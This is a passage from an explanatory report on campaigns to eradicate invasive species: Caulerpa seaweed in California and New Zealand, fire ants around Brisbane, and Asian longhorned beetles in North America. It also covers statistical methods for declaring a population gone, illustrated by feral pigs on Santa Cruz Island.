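Under the usual procedure, officials would first have listed the lagoon as impaired and then set a limit on the pollutant, which takes years. They never listed the lagoon, because many people resisted the idea that a living organism could be a pollutant. The San Diego Regional Water Quality Control Board's *Eradication of Destructive, Invasive, Non-native Seaweed Announced* concludes that waiting for a listing would probably have let the alga spread through the lagoon, and perhaps beyond it.

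The agencies formed the Southern California Caulerpa Action Team, which had no legal powers and no budget of its own. Representatives of five agencies steered the work, and funders paid the diving contractor directly or through a local foundation. The team had to negotiate with people who used the lagoon, particularly a company whose jet-ski customers could break up the alga and spread it. Boats had to stay out of most of the worst-infested area, and the city banned anchoring and fishing throughout the eastern basin. The formal plan for these restrictions dates only from June 2002. Anderson, who took part in the campaign, thinks the team should have held public workshops earlier.

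Some algae specialists wanted to study how the alga grew in California before anyone killed it, and others doubted that eradication was possible because no one had done it before. In early 2002, six of the 11 members of a scientific panel put the chance of success below 50 percent, and the other five put it at around 80 percent. By then, crews had cut the known area of live alga at Agua Hedionda by more than 99 percent.

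### Tarpaulins, chlorine and repeat surveys

The team wanted a method that would kill the alga where it grew, without scattering pieces. They tested several aquatic herbicides in small containers, but only household bleach did obvious damage within a few hours. Dredging stirred up so much sediment that divers could not see, and the team would also have had to dispose of the dredged material.

Crews covered each patch with a sheet of black plastic. The sheets ranged from about one square metre for small plants to as much as 500 square metres for the largest colonies. Crews extended each sheet past the edge of the patch and sealed it to the bottom with bags of gravel. At first, divers pumped liquid chlorine bleach under the sheets through capped openings. For smaller patches, they switched to solid chlorine tablets, which were easier to handle.

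Anderson, Tan and colleagues (2005) checked whether the treatment had worked by taking cores of sediment from under the sheets and keeping them in conditions that suited the alga (*Use of Sediment Bioassays to Verify Efficacy of Caulerpa taxifolia Eradication Treatments*). No *C. taxifolia* grew from the treated cores in tests lasting up to 108 days, while fragments planted in untreated sediment did grow. Eelgrass seedlings came up in several treated cores, so the chlorine had not killed everything.

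Divers then swam along parallel lines a metre apart, looking for alga the first round had missed, and crews covered and treated whatever they found. At Agua Hedionda the area of live alga fell from 1,047 square metres in summer 2000 to 34 in autumn 2001 and 0.4 in summer 2002. Divers last found the alga there on 11 September 2002, and at Huntington Harbour in November 2002.

To find out how much the divers overlooked, the contractor planted plastic copies of the alga where they would search. In 2005 the divers found between 48 and 66 percent of the small copies, depending on the place and season, but over the whole programme they found 89 of the 90 copies that were a metre wide. Woodfield and Merkel (2006), in *Eradication and Surveillance of Caulerpa taxifolia within Agua Hedionda Lagoon, Carlsbad, California*, combined these results from successive surveys and estimated that the alga was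 gone with 97.7 percent certainty under the worst conditions and 99.9 percent under average ones. They worked for the contractor, so they were assessing their own company's work, though the state made the final decision. Officials declared the alga eradicated from both sites on 12 July 2006, according to the Southern California Caulerpa Action Team's *Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication* (2006).

The usual figure for the total cost is $7 million. The contributions the water board lists add up to about $8.7 million, but that total includes money for education and research into new methods, and may count some federal grants twice. For Agua Hedionda alone, Woodfield and Merkel report spending of $3.34 million by the end of 2005, excluding agency staff time, whereas the Southern California Wetlands Recovery Project's *Agua Hedionda Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication Program* gives $6 million.

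### Occupied area and searched area

At Agua Hedionda the alga covered about 0.13 hectares, in patches scattered over 42 hectares of the 101-hectare lagoon, according to the Society for Ecological Restoration's *Eradication of the Invasive Seaweed Caulerpa Taxifolia from Agua Hedionda Lagoon*. Crews had to treat only the 0.13 hectares, but divers had to search the whole lagoon, nearly 800 times that area, to be sure that nothing was left. With search lines a metre apart, each full survey required about 1,000 kilometres of swimming, and the divers made seven full surveys after finding the last plant.

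Much of the money therefore went on surveying seabed where no Caulerpa was found. In 2005, the third year without a find, the programme at Agua Hedionda cost 524,000 dollars, nearly all of it for surveys. The programme cost 3.34 million dollars in total, which is about 26 million dollars per hectare of alga but only about 33,000 dollars per hectare of lagoon.

At Huntington Harbour, the alga grew as hundreds of small plants in two artificial ponds. Few of them had clear edges, so nobody could measure how much seabed they covered, and the recorded figure of 1.1 hectares is the area over which they were scattered. A database with a single column for infested area might therefore list Huntington Harbour as more than eight times the size of Agua Hedionda, although it was quicker to survey. The Californian weed records list gross and net area separately, and would have given Agua Hedionda 42 hectares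 gross and 0.13 net. Eradication was still unfinished at most weed infestations of that gross area, so the seaweed campaign did well for its size.

### Later responses in Australia, California and New Zealand

Australia found invasive *Caulerpa taxifolia* near Sydney in April 2000, two months before California did. By the time Walters wrote in 2009, it had infested ten coastal lakes and estuaries in New South Wales and two waterways in South Australia. The only Australian eradication that Walters records is at West Lakes in Adelaide, an artificial saltwater basin 7 kilometres long and a few hundred metres wide. Managers killed the alga by letting in fresh water to lower the salinity, which would have been impossible on an open coast. The alga survived in the Port River, the other South Australian waterway.

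In 2021 divers found a related species, *Caulerpa prolifera*, in Newport Bay, between the two earlier Californian sites. Crews removed it with suction pumps. California's 2001 ban on selling and owning *Caulerpa* covered nine species but not this one, although members of the action team had wanted to ban the whole genus.

New Zealand is fighting two other species, *Caulerpa brachypus* and *Caulerpa parvifolia*, on a much larger scale. Exotic *Caulerpa* was first found there in 2021 at Great Barrier Island, off Auckland, where it now covers an area of more than 1,100 rugby fields, or roughly 1,000 hectares. It was found farther north, in the Bay of Islands, in May 2023. It was still spreading across the upper North Island in late June 2026, according to *Invasive Seaweed Threatens Northern Waters As Authorities Urge Boaties To Act* (Husband, 2026).

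Small new patches are easier to manage. On 4 June 2026, council divers on a routine survey found a patch about a metre wide at the entrance to Whangārei Harbour. The next day they anchored a mat over it and put chlorine underneath. When they lifted the mat a week later, the alga was dead (Te Ao Māori News, *Invasive Caulerpa seaweed reaches Whangārei Harbour for first time, horrifying locals*, 2026). Further dives nearby found nothing, according to Northland Regional Council's *Small patch of exotic Caulerpa detected and treated in Whangārei Harbour* (2026). The council thinks a boat probably brought the alga.

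Researchers have used boat movements to decide where to look next. Marine Technology News' *Boat Movements Used to Forecast Invasive Seaweed Spread* describes how they identified 4,000 times that boats from infested areas had anchored in Northland, and from these picked out 13 high-risk sites.

In 2024, the government allocated 10 million New Zealand dollars to develop three tools for dense beds: an ultraviolet lamp, an enclosure that holds chlorine over the seabed, and a remote-controlled underwater dredge. The dredge worked well mechanically in trials at Omākiwi Cove in the Bay of Islands, according to the New Zealand Government's *$6 million caulerpa removal tool shows promise in Northland* (2026). But most of the alga there had died back naturally before the trials, so they could not show how well the dredge clears a dense bed. Natural dieback also makes any treatment harder to judge,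 because some of the alga might have disappeared anyway.

### How much speed explains

| Site | Found | Probable time there before discovery | Extent when found | Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco | 1984 | Short | 1 m² | Open coast | Spread to six countries by 2000 |
| Port Hacking, Sydney | April 2000 | 2 years | Not recorded here | Estuary | Not eradicated by 2009 |
| Lake Conjola, New South Wales | April 2000 | 5 to 13 years | About 30% of the lake floor in a 2004 report | Coastal lake | Not eradicated by 2009 |
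| Agua Hedionda | June 2000 | At least 4 years | 0.13 ha over 42 ha | Lagoon | Eradicated |
| Huntington Harbour | July 2000 | At least 2 years | Scattered over 1.1 ha | Ponds | Eradicated |
| Whangārei Harbour | June 2026 | Unknown | About 1 m² | Harbour entrance | Known patch dead |

California discovered the invasion late but reacted quickly. If the alga at Agua Hedionda began as a patch of one square metre four years before discovery, it grew nearly sixfold a year, about as fast as it first did in Monaco. At that rate, the 17 days before treatment added less than 10 percent to its area, whereas a year's delay would have multiplied it nearly sixfold. A month's delay would probably have made little difference to the area crews had to treat. The greater danger was that a fragment could reach the open coast on any day.

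How long the alga had been present does not distinguish the successful eradications from the failed ones. The infestation at Port Hacking was probably younger than the one at Agua Hedionda, yet the alga was still at Port Hacking nine years later. All three successful eradications were in sheltered water that managers could search and treat, and two of the three water bodies were artificial. Shelter alone was not enough, since eradication failed at Lake Conjola, which is also sheltered.

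It is unclear whether a quick response in 1989 would have saved the Mediterranean. The alga covered a hectare off Monaco, about eight times its area at Agua Hedionda. By about 1990 it was growing on rock, sand and mud at depths of 3 to 35 metres on a fairly exposed site, according to *Introduction et invasion de l'algue tropicale Caulerpa taxifolia en Méditerranée nord-occidentale*. Plastic sheets would have been hard to seal against rock, and nobody had yet shown that chlorine worked. Even after its success in the lagoon, the Californian team was spending about 600,000 dollars on methods for open water. In 1984, when the alga covered only a square metre, a few divers could probably have removed it, much as divers did at Whangārei.

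California acted fast partly because its scientists had watched the Mediterranean fail, so the two cases are not a clean comparison of fast and slow responses. A fast response to one patch may achieve little on its own. Divers in Whangārei, New Zealand, took a day to start treatment, compared with 17 days in California, but boats can still bring new fragments from Great Barrier Island, 140 kilometres away.

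## Campaigns that last decades: fire ants and Asian longhorned beetles

California cleared *Caulerpa taxifolia* from two sheltered sites in six years, but some campaigns continue for decades without eradicating their target. Australia has been trying to eradicate the red imported fire ant from around Brisbane since 2001, and the United States has been fighting the Asian longhorned beetle, which kills maples and other hardwoods, since 1996. The ants now occupy far more land than when their campaign began, while the beetle has disappeared from most of the places it reached.

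### How fire ants spread and how bait kills them

The red imported fire ant comes from South America and has a painful sting. A colony nests in soil around a queen, who lays up to 2,000 eggs a day. It also raises winged queens and males, which mate in the air. Each mated queen then lands, sheds her wings and digs a chamber to raise her first workers. Queens can fly as far as 5 kilometres, according to Australian Pesticides Map's *Fire ant eradication program under scrutiny as woman left fighting infestation alone*, though most land much closer. People carry colonies farther in mulch, turf, potted plants and soil on shipping containers. During floods, the ants link together into rafts and drift to new ground.

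Some fire ant colonies have many queens. They spread mainly on foot, when a few queens leave with a group of workers and nest nearby. They advance more slowly than single-queen colonies but pack more nests into the same area.

The usual bait is corn grit soaked in oil that contains either a slow-acting poison or a growth regulator, a chemical that stops the colony from producing new workers. Foraging ants carry the grit into the nest and share the oil mouth to mouth until some reaches the queen. A fast poison would kill the foragers before they fed her. With a growth regulator, the colony dwindles over weeks or months as its existing workers die, so residents may think the bait has failed.

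Fire ants find the bait themselves, as rats on islands do, so crews do not have to find each nest. But crews have to treat a large area several times, in dry weather, while queens arrive from land not yet treated.

### The United States from 1957 to the 1970s

In 1957, Congress funded a joint federal and state campaign to eradicate the fire ant from the whole South. Aircraft first spread heptachlor and dieldrin, persistent insecticides that also killed birds and fish, and in the 1960s they switched to a bait containing mirex, another persistent insecticide. Hoffmann, Luque and colleagues (2016), in *Improving invasive ant eradication as a conservation tool*, put the area treated over 16 years at more than 56 million hectares, roughly the size of France. Some of that land was treated several times. The campaign is usually said to have cost about $170 million by 1981.

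The treatments killed huge numbers of fire ants but did not eradicate them. Queens from untreated land recolonised the cleared ground. The chemicals had also killed native ants, which eat newly landed queens, so fire ants often recovered faster than their competitors. The Environmental Protection Agency ended the use of mirex in the late 1970s, after residues turned up in wildlife and human fat, and the campaign ended too because nobody had a substitute ready. Hoffmann and colleagues describe Australian programmes against the Argentine ant that covered tens of thousands of hectares and also ended when governments banned the insecticides they relied on.

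### Brisbane since 2001

Officials found fire ants in Brisbane in 2001, but a later review suggested they may have been there since about 1992. The ants formed two genetically distinct populations about 20 kilometres apart. One, around the port, covered 8,300 hectares. Crews eradicated it by spreading bait by hand and from the air and by drenching nests with insecticide. This is the largest ant eradication on record. The other population covered more than 20,000 hectares of the city, and its ants have since moved back into some of the land crews had cleared.

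That second population now covers about 700,000 hectares of south-east Queensland, according to HeadTopics' *Multiple-queen fire ant colony found in Auburn as NSW scales up response*, a news report from late 2026. The Australian Pesticides Map gives more than 800,000. If the infestation were a circle, its radius would have grown from about 8 kilometres in 2001 to 47 now, or roughly 1.6 kilometres a year. A queen can fly farther than that in a day, so the campaign may have slowed the spread, but there is no untreated infestation in Brisbane to compare it with.

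In 2021 a strategic review concluded that the programme needed an extra 200 to 300 million Australian dollars a year for ten years. The Australian Senate opened an inquiry in October 2023, and the committee reported in April 2024. Its chair wrote in the *Chair's foreword* that the programme had largely contained the ants to south-east Queensland but had "not been close to eradicating them". He blamed funding shortfalls, bureaucracy, poor coordination between governments and a reluctance to involve industry. The Australian Senate's *Red imported fire ants in Australia* (2024) recommended that governments check whether the budget was large enough to eradicate the ants by 2032, the official target, and then fund the work without interruption. Alsop's *Senate report calls for moves to limit spread of fire ants* (2024) notes that the report also criticised the programme's lack of transparency.

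Governments had increased funding by then. AAP's *Authorities cop fire over response to ant super pest* puts their total commitment by 2027 at 1.28 billion Australian dollars, still well below the 2 to 3 billion that the 2021 review called for over a decade.

The programme treats the outer part of the infestation to eradicate the ants there, and plans to work inward. In the middle, it aims only to suppress them, and residents have to do much of that work by baiting their own land. This makes sense when money is limited, because killing ants at the centre does not stop the edge advancing. But colonies in the middle keep producing queens that can fly into the treated band. The programme now allows crews to treat ants up to 2 kilometres inside the planned eradication area, according to the National Fire Ant Eradication Program's *NFAEP QAO Review* (2025). Reece Pianta of the Invasive Species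 Council, a conservation group, told AAP that suppression was going so slowly that ant numbers were "skyrocketing".

Crews have also struggled to keep to schedule. By 30 October 2024 they had treated 186,649 hectares under the current plan, a little over a quarter of the infested area, according to the National Fire Ant Eradication Program (2024). In the 2024–25 season, which included a tropical cyclone, they met 67 percent of their treatment target. They have since begun baiting in winter too, after trials showed that the ants still forage in cool weather.

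As of late 2026 the campaign is better funded than ever, but the ants occupy about 35 times the area they did in its early years. In September 2025 the government announced another independent review, due to report by December 2026, according to Professional Pest Manager's *Independent Review into Fire Ant Eradication Program*.

### Small incursions and the wider ant record

New Zealand found a fire ant nest at Auckland Airport in 2001, another at the port of Napier in 2004 and a third near Napier in 2006, and eradicated all three. The 2006 nest was old enough to have released queens, so officials restricted the movement of soil and searched the surrounding area. New Zealand checks its ports for foreign ants every year, which gives it a good chance of finding a nest before many queens have flown.

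Australia has done as well against small incursions. Besides the ants in Brisbane, it has eradicated seven other incursions, all linked to ports and airports, including one at Yarwun, near Gladstone, that covered 71 hectares. These eradications show that its agencies can kill fire ants, despite their failure in south-east Queensland, where they found the main Brisbane population after it had been growing for perhaps nine years.

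The pattern holds for other ants. Hoffmann and colleagues collected 316 eradication campaigns against 11 species, and counted a campaign as successful if two years of monitoring found no ants. Of these, 144 had succeeded, 74 had failed and 98 had no known outcome, mostly because they were still running. The successes cleared about 9,500 hectares in total, including 8,300 at the port of Brisbane and nearly 1,000 across 13 other campaigns of at least 10 hectares each. The remaining successes averaged about 2 hectares.

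The 66 percent success rate among finished campaigns comes mostly from plots smaller than a city block. It may understate how often persistence succeeds, because Hoffmann and colleagues counted each repeated attempt on the same population as a separate campaign, and all but the last as failures.

Their figures are less useful for choosing a poison. Campaigns that used only hydramethylnon, a slow stomach poison, succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those that used only fipronil, a nerve poison. But most of the hydramethylnon campaigns targeted the bigheaded ant, while most of the fipronil campaigns targeted the yellow crazy ant, so the difference may be due to the species of ant.

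### Why a wood-boring beetle is hard to find

The Asian longhorned beetle probably reached the United States in wooden packing material. A female chews 60 to 90 pits in a tree's bark and lays one egg in each, according to WFMJ's *Feds announce plans to battle tree killing beetles in Ohio, other states*. The larvae bore into the wood and stay there until they emerge as adults, each leaving a round hole about as wide as a pencil. In South Carolina's warm climate, the life cycle can take as little as ten months. Until the adults emerge, the only outward signs are the pits and some sawdust, often high in the crown.

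Inspectors look for these signs from the ground with binoculars or by climbing the tree, because no lure attracts the beetle strongly enough to replace visual inspection. But the beetle is a much easier target than the emerald ash borer in one respect. Most adults stay within a few hundred metres of the tree they came from, and many lay their eggs on that tree until it dies. An infestation therefore stays compact for years unless people move it in firewood.

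Once inspectors confirm an infested tree, crews fell it and chip or burn the wood. The agency in charge, the US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), then bans moving firewood, nursery trees and green lumber out of a quarantine zone. Crews may also fell healthy trees nearby or inject them with insecticide. On Long Island in 2025, they found four infested trees and treated 433 healthy ones within a quarter of a mile.

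Felling healthy trees makes up for the infested trees that inspectors miss. If the number of infested trees doubles between surveys and crews remove only 60 percent of them each time, eradication takes dozens of surveys, and one survey of a large area can take several years. On Staten Island, inspectors found only 57 infested trees, but crews removed 10,325 trees and eradicated the Asian longhorned beetle in six years.

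### Results of the beetle campaigns

The table shows the main infestations in North America and some of those in Europe. Most of the American tree counts come from APHIS (2024), but the totals for campaigns still running are more recent. The eradication dates come from an order that APHIS (2026) issued on 1 September. A dash marks a missing total.

| Infestation | Found | Infested trees | Trees removed | Outcome by September 2026 |
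|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn and Queens, New York | 1996 | 4,158 | – | Eradicated 2019 |
| Central Long Island, New York | 1996 | 2,921 | 8,848 | Under way, parts cleared |
| Chicago, Illinois | 1998 | – | More than 1,500 | Eradicated 2008 |
| Manhattan, New York | 1999 | 110 | 130 | Eradicated 2013 |
| Islip, New York | About 1999 | 27 | About 180 | Eradicated 2011 |
| Jersey City, New Jersey | 2002 | – | About 22,000 with the next row | Eradicated 2008 |
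| Middlesex and Union Counties, New Jersey | 2004 | – | See above | Eradicated 2013 |
| Toronto and Vaughan, Ontario | 2003 | – | More than 25,000 | Eradicated 2013 |
| Staten Island, New York | 2007 | 57 | 10,325 | Eradicated 2013 |
| Worcester, Massachusetts | 2008 | 24,203 | About 36,000 | Under way, parts cleared |
| Boston, Massachusetts | 2010 | 6 | – | Eradicated 2014 |
| Clermont County, Ohio | 2011 | 21,894 | 118,460 | Under way, parts cleared |
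| Mississauga, Ontario | 2013 | – | About 7,500 | Eradicated 2020 |
| Charleston area, South Carolina | 2020 | 13,140 | 34,410 | Under way, quarantine growing |
| Paddock Wood, England | 2012 | 66 | About 2,200 | Eradicated 2019 |
| Braunau, Austria | 2001 | – | – | Eradicated 2013 |
| Switzerland, four sites | 2011–15 | – | – | Eradicated by 2019 |

Italy has had more trouble than its neighbours, with infestations in several regions since 2007 and some campaigns lasting more than a decade.

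Pluess and colleagues analyzed 136 campaigns and counted those still running in December 2009 as failures. By that measure, one of ten campaigns against the Asian longhorned beetle had succeeded. Their ten can't be matched exactly to the table, which divides campaigns differently, but the table contains ten North American campaigns that began before 2010. Agencies had declared success in two of these, Chicago and Jersey City, by the end of 2009. Eight have now succeeded, and the other two are still running.

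The success rate depends on whether one counts campaigns or states and provinces. New York accounts for five of the ten campaigns and has finished four, but it still has the beetle. By state and province, the beetle is gone from Illinois, New Jersey and Ontario and remains in New York and Massachusetts, which makes three successes out of five. Adding Ohio and South Carolina, where campaigns began later, makes it three out of seven.

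The unfinished campaigns against the Asian longhorned beetle are the largest. About nine in ten of the infested trees recorded in the United States were in the four places where the beetle survives. Eradication took four years in Boston, where six trees were infested. The median for the ten successful North American campaigns was between nine and ten years, so the six years spent so far in South Carolina are not yet a sign of failure, but the 30 years on Long Island are far outside the usual range.

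Experience helped too. Chicago found the beetle two years after New York, by which time officials knew more about how it behaved. Christine Markham, then the programme's national director, said in *Chicago vs. the Asian Longhorned Beetle* that the beetle had been harder to fight in New York.

### What keeps a slow campaign going

None of the 14 North American beetle campaigns in the table has been abandoned. One reason is that the beetle spreads slowly, so a year of poor work sets a campaign back less than it would against an insect that flies far. Another is that the possible losses are large. APHIS's *PPQ 2025 Annual Report* cites an estimate that the beetle could destroy more than 2 trillion dollars' worth of trees nationwide. That is close to a worst case, but even a small fraction of it would justify the programme's budget.

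The programme also gives its funders visible results by clearing and releasing one district at a time instead of waiting for a whole state. In 2025 it lifted the quarantine on the town of Holden, Massachusetts, and part of an Ohio township, and in July 2026 it did the same for 7.4 square miles of Long Island. Residents of these places can move firewood again. Inspectors can also work where the beetle remains, provided that it has gone from the released area.

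Fire ant managers in Brisbane have had fewer such results. Their campaign has continued mostly because of the cost of stopping. By one estimate, the ants could cost more than 2 billion Australian dollars a year if they spread across Australia, and most of the continent is still free of them. The same argument would justify a campaign that only contained the ants, so it does not show that eradication is on track.

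Money can run out even when a campaign is working. In one session, Oregon's legislature allocated nothing for a campaign against the Japanese beetle, a crop and garden pest whose numbers had been falling for eight years. It later restored 1.8 million dollars for two years, according to the Oregon Department of Agriculture's *Legislature approves funding for Japanese Beetle Program*. In north Queensland, a campaign against yellow crazy ants has cleared more than 1,255 hectares, and a 2025 review found that full eradication was achievable only if funding continued, according to 4CA's *Yellow Crazy Ant eradication milestone highlights need for continued federal funding* (2026). The cleared area is larger than the combined area of all the successful eradications in the 2016 ant review, excluding the one at the port of Brisbane.

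### Finds per unit of search

A manager asking for another ten years of money needs a way to show that the population is shrinking towards zero. The raw number of finds is a poor guide because it rises when crews search more. Dividing finds by the amount of searching removes most of that effect. The figures below cover the 2025 financial year and come from the APHIS annual report.

| Quarantine | Trees surveyed | New infested trees | Finds per 10,000 trees |
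|---|---|---|---|
| Worcester, Massachusetts | 173,047 | 0 | 0 |
| Long Island, New York | 72,574 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Clermont County, Ohio | 250,803 | 37 | 1.5 |
| South Carolina | 85,538 | 777 | 91 |

By this measure, three of the four unfinished campaigns are close to zero. Inspectors in Worcester last found the beetle in July 2021, according to APHIS's *ALB National Overview 2025* (2025). The 2025 survey covered dense, hard-to-reach woodland.

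South Carolina's rate is much higher, but it has fallen. By January 2022 crews had surveyed 76,614 trees and found 5,579 infested, or 728 per 10,000, according to 55KRC's *Asian longhorn beetle update* (2022). They found about 153 infested trees per 10,000 surveyed from then until September 2025, and about 77 from September 2025 to July 2026. The last two rates are based on totals from Clemson University (2025) and its *July 2026 Asian Longhorned Beetle (ALB) Cooperative Eradication Program Community Update* (2026).

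Some of this drop in the rate would have happened even if the beetles had not declined, because crews start where residents report dying trees and then move outward into healthier woods. The most reliable comparison is between surveys of the same trees with the same method in different years.

Changes in survey rules can instead raise the rate. Since 2024 APHIS has stopped resurveying some low-risk ground after repeated clear surveys. Dawson, in *Asian Longhorned Beetle Program Implements Dynamic New Survey Approach*, reports that this covers more than 13,000 acres (about 5,300 hectares). Leaving out trees that are almost certainly clean will raise the number of finds per tree surveyed, even if the infestation has not changed.

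Where a good lure exists, permanent traps give a more consistent measure. Oregon's traps caught 1,918 Japanese beetles in 2025, 92 percent fewer than in 2016 and 65 percent fewer than in 2024. The average decline since 2016 is about 24 percent a year. At that rate, the catch would take another 27 years to fall below one beetle, but at the 2025 rate it would take about seven. Both estimates depend on a steady decline, but most of the 2025 catch came from a single home, so successful treatment there could shorten the campaign considerably.

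### Distance of new finds from old ones

Crews can find fewer invaders per unit of search while the invasion spreads outside the area they are searching, so managers also have to look at where new finds occur. When a campaign is moving toward eradication, new finds lie among the old ones, and the boundary of the infestation holds or shrinks. Finds beyond the boundary mean that crews had not found the full extent of the infestation or that the invader is still spreading.

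In South Carolina these two measures are moving in opposite directions. In August 2025, off-duty inspectors spotted beetle damage in Mount Pleasant, 15 to 20 miles (24 to 32 kilometres) east of the main infestation. No beetle flies that far, so someone probably carried infested wood there. By July 2026 crews had found 313 infested trees in Mount Pleasant, most of them since September 2025. Over the same ten months they found only about 70 to 120 more in the original quarantine, so beetles there appear to be getting scarce. But crews found new pockets outside the original boundary around Hollywood, and on 1 September 2026 APHIS expanded the quarantine by 25.2 square miles there and 16.5 in Mount Pleasant.

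Clemson University's *Clemson refines Asian longhorned beetle quarantine* (2026) describes the revised boundaries as a sign of better knowledge and "not a setback". That description is fair for Mount Pleasant, where surveys showed a smaller infestation than officials had feared and the state reduced its own provisional quarantine. It is less convincing for Hollywood, where crews found beetles beyond the boundary after five years of surveys, which may mean that more work remains than officials had thought.

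The total quarantined area doesn't show these differences. In April 2025 it was 273.4 square miles across four states. Since then, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio have released about 26 square miles, including roughly 4,000 acres in Ohio (*ODA releasing approximately 4,000 acres from Asian Longhorn Beetle Quarantine*, Ohio's Country Journal, 2026), and South Carolina has added nearly 42. The national total has therefore risen by about 6 percent, even though three of the four campaigns are closer to finishing.

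A distant find may also be a new arrival unrelated to the old population. On 23 September 2026 a trap caught fire ants at a freight centre in Enfield, Sydney. HeadTopics' *Second red imported fire ant nest found in Auburn, Sydney* reports that Scott Charlton, the state's chief invasive species officer, said modelling gave a 93 percent chance that ants had spread within 500 metres of the site and a 23 percent chance that they had reached the zone out to 2 kilometres. Weeks later a member of the public reported a nest in Auburn, more than 6 kilometres away. The nest may have been a year old. It held several queens, and was the first colony of this type recorded in New South Wales.

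Officials do not think that the two finds are connected, and suspect imported goods in both cases. If they are right, the Auburn find is little evidence of how far the Enfield ants had spread, but it suggests that ants are getting through the port checks. Genetic tests can help show whether finds are connected, as they do when rats reappear on an island. Until then, it is safer to treat a distant find as evidence that the search area is too small. Bermuda, which first detected fire ants in November 2025, widened its treatment radius from 200 to 500 metres after a later find near the docks, making the area around each site more than six times as large.

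The Queensland Government (2026) announced in July that aerial baiting around Brisbane had cut fire ant numbers by an average of 86 percent "in some of the most heavily infested areas". If that is accurate, it should spare residents many stings, and fewer queens should fly out of those areas. The population there should also shrink as long as the surviving colonies multiply less than sevenfold before the next treatment. But the government chose which areas to report, and the figure does not measure finds per search across the whole infestation or how far the infestation extends. Ants can decline in the densest part of an infestation while its edge moves outward. A retreating outer edge, with no new nests beyond it, would be much stronger evidence that the campaign can meet its 2032 target.

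## Declaring a population gone and keeping it out

When crews stop finding an invader, managers have to decide whether it is gone or only too rare to find. If they declare success too early, the survivors multiply unnoticed. Campbell, Cruz and colleagues report that managers on Pinta, a Galápagos island of 5,940 hectares, twice declared feral goats eradicated while some were still alive. If managers keep searching after the invader is gone, they spend money that could have paid for another campaign.

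### Waiting periods

Most agencies declare a population gone after a fixed period without a find. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley, 2023) gives the usual rules of thumb as two years for animals and three to five for weeds. These periods don't depend on how thoroughly anyone searched. Two years without a find would meet the rule for animals whether trained dogs patrolled every week or a ranger visited once.

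Data from Panetta and colleagues suggest that the waiting period for weeds can be too short. On the curves they fitted to records of branched broomrape and chromolaena, a patch with no plants for three years still had roughly a one in seven chance of producing one later, though the curves fit the records loosely. Some chromolaena patches produced plants again in what would have been their seventh clear year, when the programme was about to count them as eradicated, but only seven patches had been clear for that long.

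### Turning clear searches into a probability

The alternative to a waiting period is to calculate the probability that the species is gone, given that searches found none. This probability of absence depends on the prior, *P*, which is the probability that the population was already gone when the confirming searches began, and the surveillance sensitivity, *S*, which is the probability that the searches would have found a survivor if there was one.

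Searches can find nothing for two reasons. Either the population has gone, which has probability *P*, or it survives and the searchers missed it, which has probability (1 − *P*)(1 − *S*). Added together, these come to 1 − *S*(1 − *P*). The probability of absence is the share of that total in which the population has really gone:

probability of absence = *P* / (1 − *S*(1 − *P*)).

For example, suppose managers have just finished baiting rats on 1,000 islands, and the prior probability that rats are gone from each is 0.90. Rats have gone from 900 islands and survive on 100. If the searches have a sensitivity of 0.53, crews find rats on 53 of the 100 and miss them on 47. That leaves 947 islands with no finds, of which 900, or 95 percent, are clear. To reach 99 percent, crews could miss rats on no more than nine islands, which requires a sensitivity of 0.91.

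The table gives the sensitivity required for other priors.

| Prior | Sensitivity needed for 95% | Sensitivity needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

The prior is the weakest part of the calculation. Analysts take it from expert opinion, from the record of similar campaigns or from a simulation of the killing. A manager who believes in the campaign may set it too high. If the true prior in the example were 0.6, the searches, with a sensitivity of 0.53, would raise the probability of absence to only 76 percent.

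Sensitivity is easier to measure. Researchers can plant decoys, as the divers in California did with plastic seaweed, or work out how likely a trap is to catch an animal living at a given distance. Ramsey and colleagues describe a model in which the chance of detection per night falls with distance *d* from the centre of the animal's home range, usually as

*g*₀ · exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²),

where *g*₀ is the chance at the centre and *σ* grows with the size of the home range. Suppose that *g*₀ is 5 percent and that a trap stays out for 60 nights. It has a 95 percent chance of detecting an animal centred on the trap, 33 percent at a distance of 2*σ* and only 3 percent at 3*σ*. Analysts divide the whole area into cells, calculate the chance of detection in each, and give more weight to cells where a survivor is more likely to live. They usually assume that only one cell is occupied, because the last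 survivor is the hardest to find.

Managers can also use this calculation to decide where to search next. *Using spatially explicit surveillance models to provide confidence in the eradication*, which applied it to Argentine ants, recommends it for finding gaps in past surveys where survivors could be living.

### Pigs on Santa Cruz Island

Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison's *Quantifying eradication success* (2009) applied this kind of analysis to feral pigs on Santa Cruz Island, which covers 24,599 hectares off southern California. The contractor, Prohunt, divided the island into five fenced zones and began hunting in 2005. Its hunters killed 5,036 pigs, and the campaign cost $5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Island pig eradication completed*.

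Teams using traps and helicopters removed more than 90 percent of the pigs. Teams with dogs then swept each zone twice and went back to the places most likely to still hold pigs. The figures below combine the results for all five zones from the contractor's own account, *A New Approach for Ungulate Eradication* (Macdonald and Walker 2008).

| Ground search | Hunter-days | Pigs killed | Pigs per 100 hunter-days |
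|---|---|---|---|
| First sweep | 593 | 211 | 36 |
| Second sweep | 518 | 47 | 9 |
| Return to likely spots | 81 | 3 | 4 |

Such records can be used to estimate roughly how many pigs the hunters missed. If the two sweeps were equally thorough, each killed about 78 percent of the pigs present, leaving about 13 after the second. Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison modelled each hunting method separately and used the results to estimate how much more searching would justify declaring the pigs eradicated.

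The estimate assumes that the last pigs are as easy to find as the earlier ones. In *Facing the dilemma at eradication's end*, Morrison, Macdonald and colleagues (2007) ask how managers can know that pigs are gone and not just better at escaping detection. Prohunt tried to keep pigs from learning to avoid hunters. It used traps first because they caught whole family groups without a chase. Helicopter crews then had only small groups to deal with, and few pigs escaped to become wary of the dogs.

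The contractor also released captured pigs with radio collars. Pigs are less sociable than goats, but the collared animals still led hunters to 94 others. Once they stopped meeting uncollared pigs, the crew kept them alive as sentinels, at a density of at least one per 1,000 acres (405 hectares). For most of the monitoring period there were at least 70 sentinels, and a helicopter crew located each one every third day.

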